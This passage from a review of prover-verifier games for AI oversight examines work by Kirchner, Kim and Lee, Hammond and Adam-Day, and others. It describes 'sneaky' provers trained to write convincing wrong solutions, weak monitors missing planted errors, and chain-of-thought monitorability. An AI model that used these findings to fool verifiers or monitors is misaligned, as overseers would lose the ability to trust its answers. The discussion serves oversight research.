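Premise 6 requires correct labels and a verifier that resists every prover in the class. The experiment assumes that the labels are correct and only partly tests the verifier's resistance.

The game uses the answer key at every stage, from balancing the verifier's training data to setting the sign of the prover's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters without an answer key and used one only to measure the results. A developer who has a key can also train directly for correctness and get a more accurate model, so the game's advantage is legibility.

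To be useful for oversight, this legibility and the verifier's skill at spotting errors would have to carry over to problems without an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would achieve this, but they trained on only one dataset. They could have tested the idea by training on some subjects and checking the prover and verifier on others, with the answers hidden until the end. They also suggest replacing the key with signals such as whether a model's answers are consistent, but a system that makes the same mistake every time would pass that check.

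Kirchner and colleagues tested robustness with three kinds of attack, and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the family. If an attack fails for 8,000 training steps, that method needs at least that much training to fool the verifier. Soundness requires that no convincing wrong solution exist, and a failed attack doesn't show that. The attackers also had to write wrong solutions that were convincing on average, whereas a deployed system might need to fool its supervisor only once.

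A smaller gap between the theory and the experiment is that the verifier was trained to rank solutions to the same problem, while a supervisor with a single solution has to accept or reject it. The supervisor would need a cut-off score, and raising it would improve soundness but reduce completeness. This gap can probably be fixed, since training went much the same way in early trials where the verifier was trained to score each solution separately.

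Finally, the problems were grade-school word problems that most adults could solve in a few minutes, so the 45-second limit left the judges short of time rather than ability. Similarly, the debate experiments that hid a story from the judge left the judge short of information rather than ability. A clear layout helps a hurried reader find the step that matters, but it may help much less if the reader couldn't understand that step even with plenty of time.

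Harder problems might also change what the prover learns. The easiest way to convince the verifier may be to give a short, complete explanation, but when none exists, even the helpful prover might do better by omitting or glossing over the difficult steps. Recchia and colleagues note that if people find solutions less legible as problems get harder, researchers will need to know whether such misleading arguments are the cause. Their datasets in medicine, science, law and other subjects mark the specific errors in flawed solutions, so experimenters could use them to check whether a verifier or a person has found the actual error. The method may not work at all for some kinds of knowledge. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words that someone else could check.

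## Later experiments with provers and verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to find the right answer and explain it in the same text. It sent the verifier a single message, and the verifier was a trained model that could make mistakes. Later researchers have separated solving from explaining, let the verifier ask questions, or replaced the verifier with a program.

### A solver and a translator

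In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee divide the prover's work between two models. They first train a solver only to give correct answers. They then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. Dividing the work should avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to make its solutions checkable.

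Like the prover in the original game, the translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it sees the problem and the solver's solution, and argues for the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it also sees the right answer and argues for a different one.

The design adds a third goal, faithfulness, to completeness and soundness. A faithful translator always ends with the same answer as the solver. According to Kim and Lee's theorem, all three goals are met exactly when the players are at an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits first. The proof closely follows the one for the original game and also assumes a perfect verifier. It adds a step showing that a translator that changed the solver's answer could always get a higher reward by keeping it.

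### Did the explanations get better?

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, as solver and translator, and the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school word problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two models. They also ran their own version of the ordinary game. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 held-out problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
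|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

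The 56.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would score just as well.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, the prover kept only about 27 percent of the improvement that training for correctness achieved, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover kept about half. Kim and Lee used much weaker models, gave the sneaky prover the right answer and stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They acknowledge that the tax may have arisen mainly because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. The translator has a whole solution to work from. A fairer test would give the ordinary prover a private scratchpad, and if that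 removed most of the tax, a separate translator might be unnecessary.

Kim and Lee also acknowledge that they did no tests with people. They report that the faithful translator's texts generally became shorter and more structured, and they print one example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver's solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version says that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

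The right and wrong explanations therefore differ only in the last line. A verifier can choose between them only by noticing that the question asks for a total and doing the addition itself. One example can't show how often this happens, but here training made the solution shorter and harder to check.

### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver gets 43 percent of the problems wrong, and a faithful translator preserves those errors. Suppose the verifier accepts 95 percent of the right solutions. If it also accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones, about 93 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, about 72 percent are right. The system's accuracy is 57 percent in both cases, so the benefit of translation depends on how well the verifier detects the errors.

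In the theorem's version of the game, the faithful translator earns more for a convincing text even when the solver is wrong, so in that case both roles try to fool the verifier. Kim and Lee changed this for training. They rescale the verifier's scores for a batch of texts to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A faithful text with an above-average score earns its rescaled score if the solver is right and minus that score if the solver is wrong. Any text with an average or lower score earns −2. For example, four faithful texts with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 would earn the following rewards.

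| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.3 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing text no longer gets the highest reward. But a text that makes the error obvious would probably get a low score and a reward of −2, the lowest possible. The translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average, so it has no incentive to expose the error. Removing the −2 penalty for low scores when the solver is wrong would create that incentive, but the translator would still have to recognise the error without seeing the right answer.

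The reward also treats a translation as faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. The translator's instructions are to use the solver's reasoning, but nothing penalises it for inventing a tidier argument for the same wrong answer. A supervisor who wants to know how the solver reached its answer still has to read the original solution. The translator also can't reveal a flaw in an obfuscated argument unless it can find that flaw.

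### Letting the verifier ask questions

A verifier that receives a single text can check only what the prover chose to include. Hammond and Adam-Day study games in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. In one test problem, the verifier must decide whether two networks of about ten points are the same network drawn differently. It picks a point at random in one network and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. If the networks are the same, the prover can always answer. If three of the ten points have no match, the verifier catches a lying prover 30 percent of the time with one question and 94 percent of the time with eight. A prover that sends a single message without being questioned can avoid those three points.

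An ideal verifier that can question a single prover can check problems in PSPACE, rather than only those in NP. If it can cross-examine two provers that can't talk to each other, it can check problems in a still larger class called NEXP, where even the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long.

Their theorem uses the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error. Let L₁ be the verifier's highest chance of error on any true claim, and L₀ its highest chance of error on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise L₁ + L₀, while the prover tries to minimise L₁ − L₀, which it does by getting every claim accepted. When the verifier commits to its strategy first, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems for the problem, provided any exist. The worst case matters because a verifier that is always fooled by one false claim in 10,000 can have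 a low average error but has an L₀ of 1. Ordinary training reduces average error, and Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the worst-case training methods they describe.

In the network problem, the verifier learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly by questioning one prover. Questioning helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the problem alone, the case that matters for oversight. Debate and the version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement, although in theory they are at least as powerful. Hammond and Adam-Day think the questioning strategy is harder to learn with more provers. A protocol's power with ideal players is therefore a poor guide to what models will learn from it.

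Another experiment tested the protocols on programs. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and GPT-4o was the prover. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its description. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and those in which the verifier repeatedly questioned one or two provers gained the most, around 11 percent.

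The size of this gain depends on a weak baseline, the lone verifier. In each round the models trained only on cases the verifier had judged correctly, so a verifier that started out rejecting most programs learned to reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy hardly changed. But for every protocol, and especially for debate, adding true labels reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This suggests that interaction may be more useful for avoiding repeated failures than for raising average accuracy.

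### A verifier that is a program

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use a fixed program as the verifier instead of training one, and a person proves mathematically that the program rejects wrong answers. This proof guarantees soundness for every input and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the program's code.

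Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. A model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and gives the numbers 1 and −1 as proof. The program checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both numbers. A false claim of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A false claim of 1 fails too, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is itself a multiple of 53. No choice of proof can get a wrong answer through.

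Amit and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In one method, the model learns to imitate proofs that the program accepts. A second method then adds reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own proofs and learns from the ones the program accepts. In a third, the model imitates proofs that also include the intermediate steps of the calculation.

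| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 100 answers from the last model, about 96 come with an accepted proof and are certainly right. Two or three are right but lack a valid proof, and one or two are wrong. The user can't tell the last two groups apart and has to treat both as unverified. The method therefore gives up some completeness, and the model is guaranteed to produce a proof only on average. Without the intermediate steps, more than a third of the model's right answers lacked a valid proof.

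Zhang and colleagues point out that a self-proving model's answers are checked when it is used, whereas prover–verifier games have mainly been used to train models. A user of a self-proving model therefore doesn't have to rely on good behaviour in training carrying over to a new question. But the scope is very narrow, because someone has to define a right answer precisely enough to write a program that checks it, and current methods need a separate model for each task. Amit and colleagues note that models which write proofs in formal languages such as Lean also count as self-proving, which widens the scope to a lot of mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day designed their game for cases where a formal definition is impractical, such as a program with an ordinary-language description that is too hard to turn into a formal specification.

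Amit and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models, as an implementation of their second method. But when the reward comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key, that check works only in training. On a new question, the user has the model's reasoning but no answer key or proof.

### Can weaker readers follow reasoning models?

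Current reasoning models may have the same problem as the model Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness, whose solutions became hard to follow. Roytburg and colleagues studied 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave two small models increasingly long parts of each correct solution, from the first few percent to the whole. They scored each solution by how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all these lengths.

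GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th for helping weaker ones. However, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. Ranking the models by their overall results gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero for 12 models. The evidence shows that an accurate model can write reasoning that is of little use to a weaker one, but not that more accurate models are generally less helpful.

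The study also can't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in size, data and developer. A closer repeat of the earlier experiment would score one model's reasoning at several points during training. The most helpful reasoning tended to be long, at around 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for Kimi and DeepSeek-R1. A small model can read that in seconds, but a person with 45 seconds per solution could not finish it.

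Evidence on the most capable closed models is thinner, because outsiders usually see only summaries of their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly. But a comment on *the unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter suspects that o3's language drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes difficulty reproducing such text in open models and warns that model judges cannot always detect it.

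OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' reasoning because it monitors that reasoning for misbehaviour. A separate translator fits this policy, since it leaves the solver's reasoning unchanged. Outsiders have little way to track how legible that reasoning remains. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of reasoning quality and monitoring, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

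Even when reasoning is readable, it may not be clear which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the importance of each step by how much including it changed the model's expected reward. Capable model judges reading the text identified the important steps only somewhat better than a simple baseline.

### Which errors a weak monitor can see

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether whole solutions were right. Some of the wrong solutions contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end. This tests whether a weak reader can see the error in a clear account of a wrong solution, as translation requires.

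In mathematics, the monitors did better with models whose reasoning had scored as more helpful. Their F1 score on Kimi's solutions was 0.93 for planted errors and 0.80 for natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, it was 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for natural ones. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so they may also have been harder to spot for reasons other than style.

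On the logic puzzles, more helpful reasoning reduced false alarms but did not increase the share of errors that the main monitor caught. For a supervisor worried about wrong answers getting through, reducing false alarms is less useful than catching more errors. On graduate-level science, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think the small models lacked the necessary facts. A translator can write out every step of a chemistry argument, but a verifier that lacks information about how a compound reacts will still miss a false statement about it.
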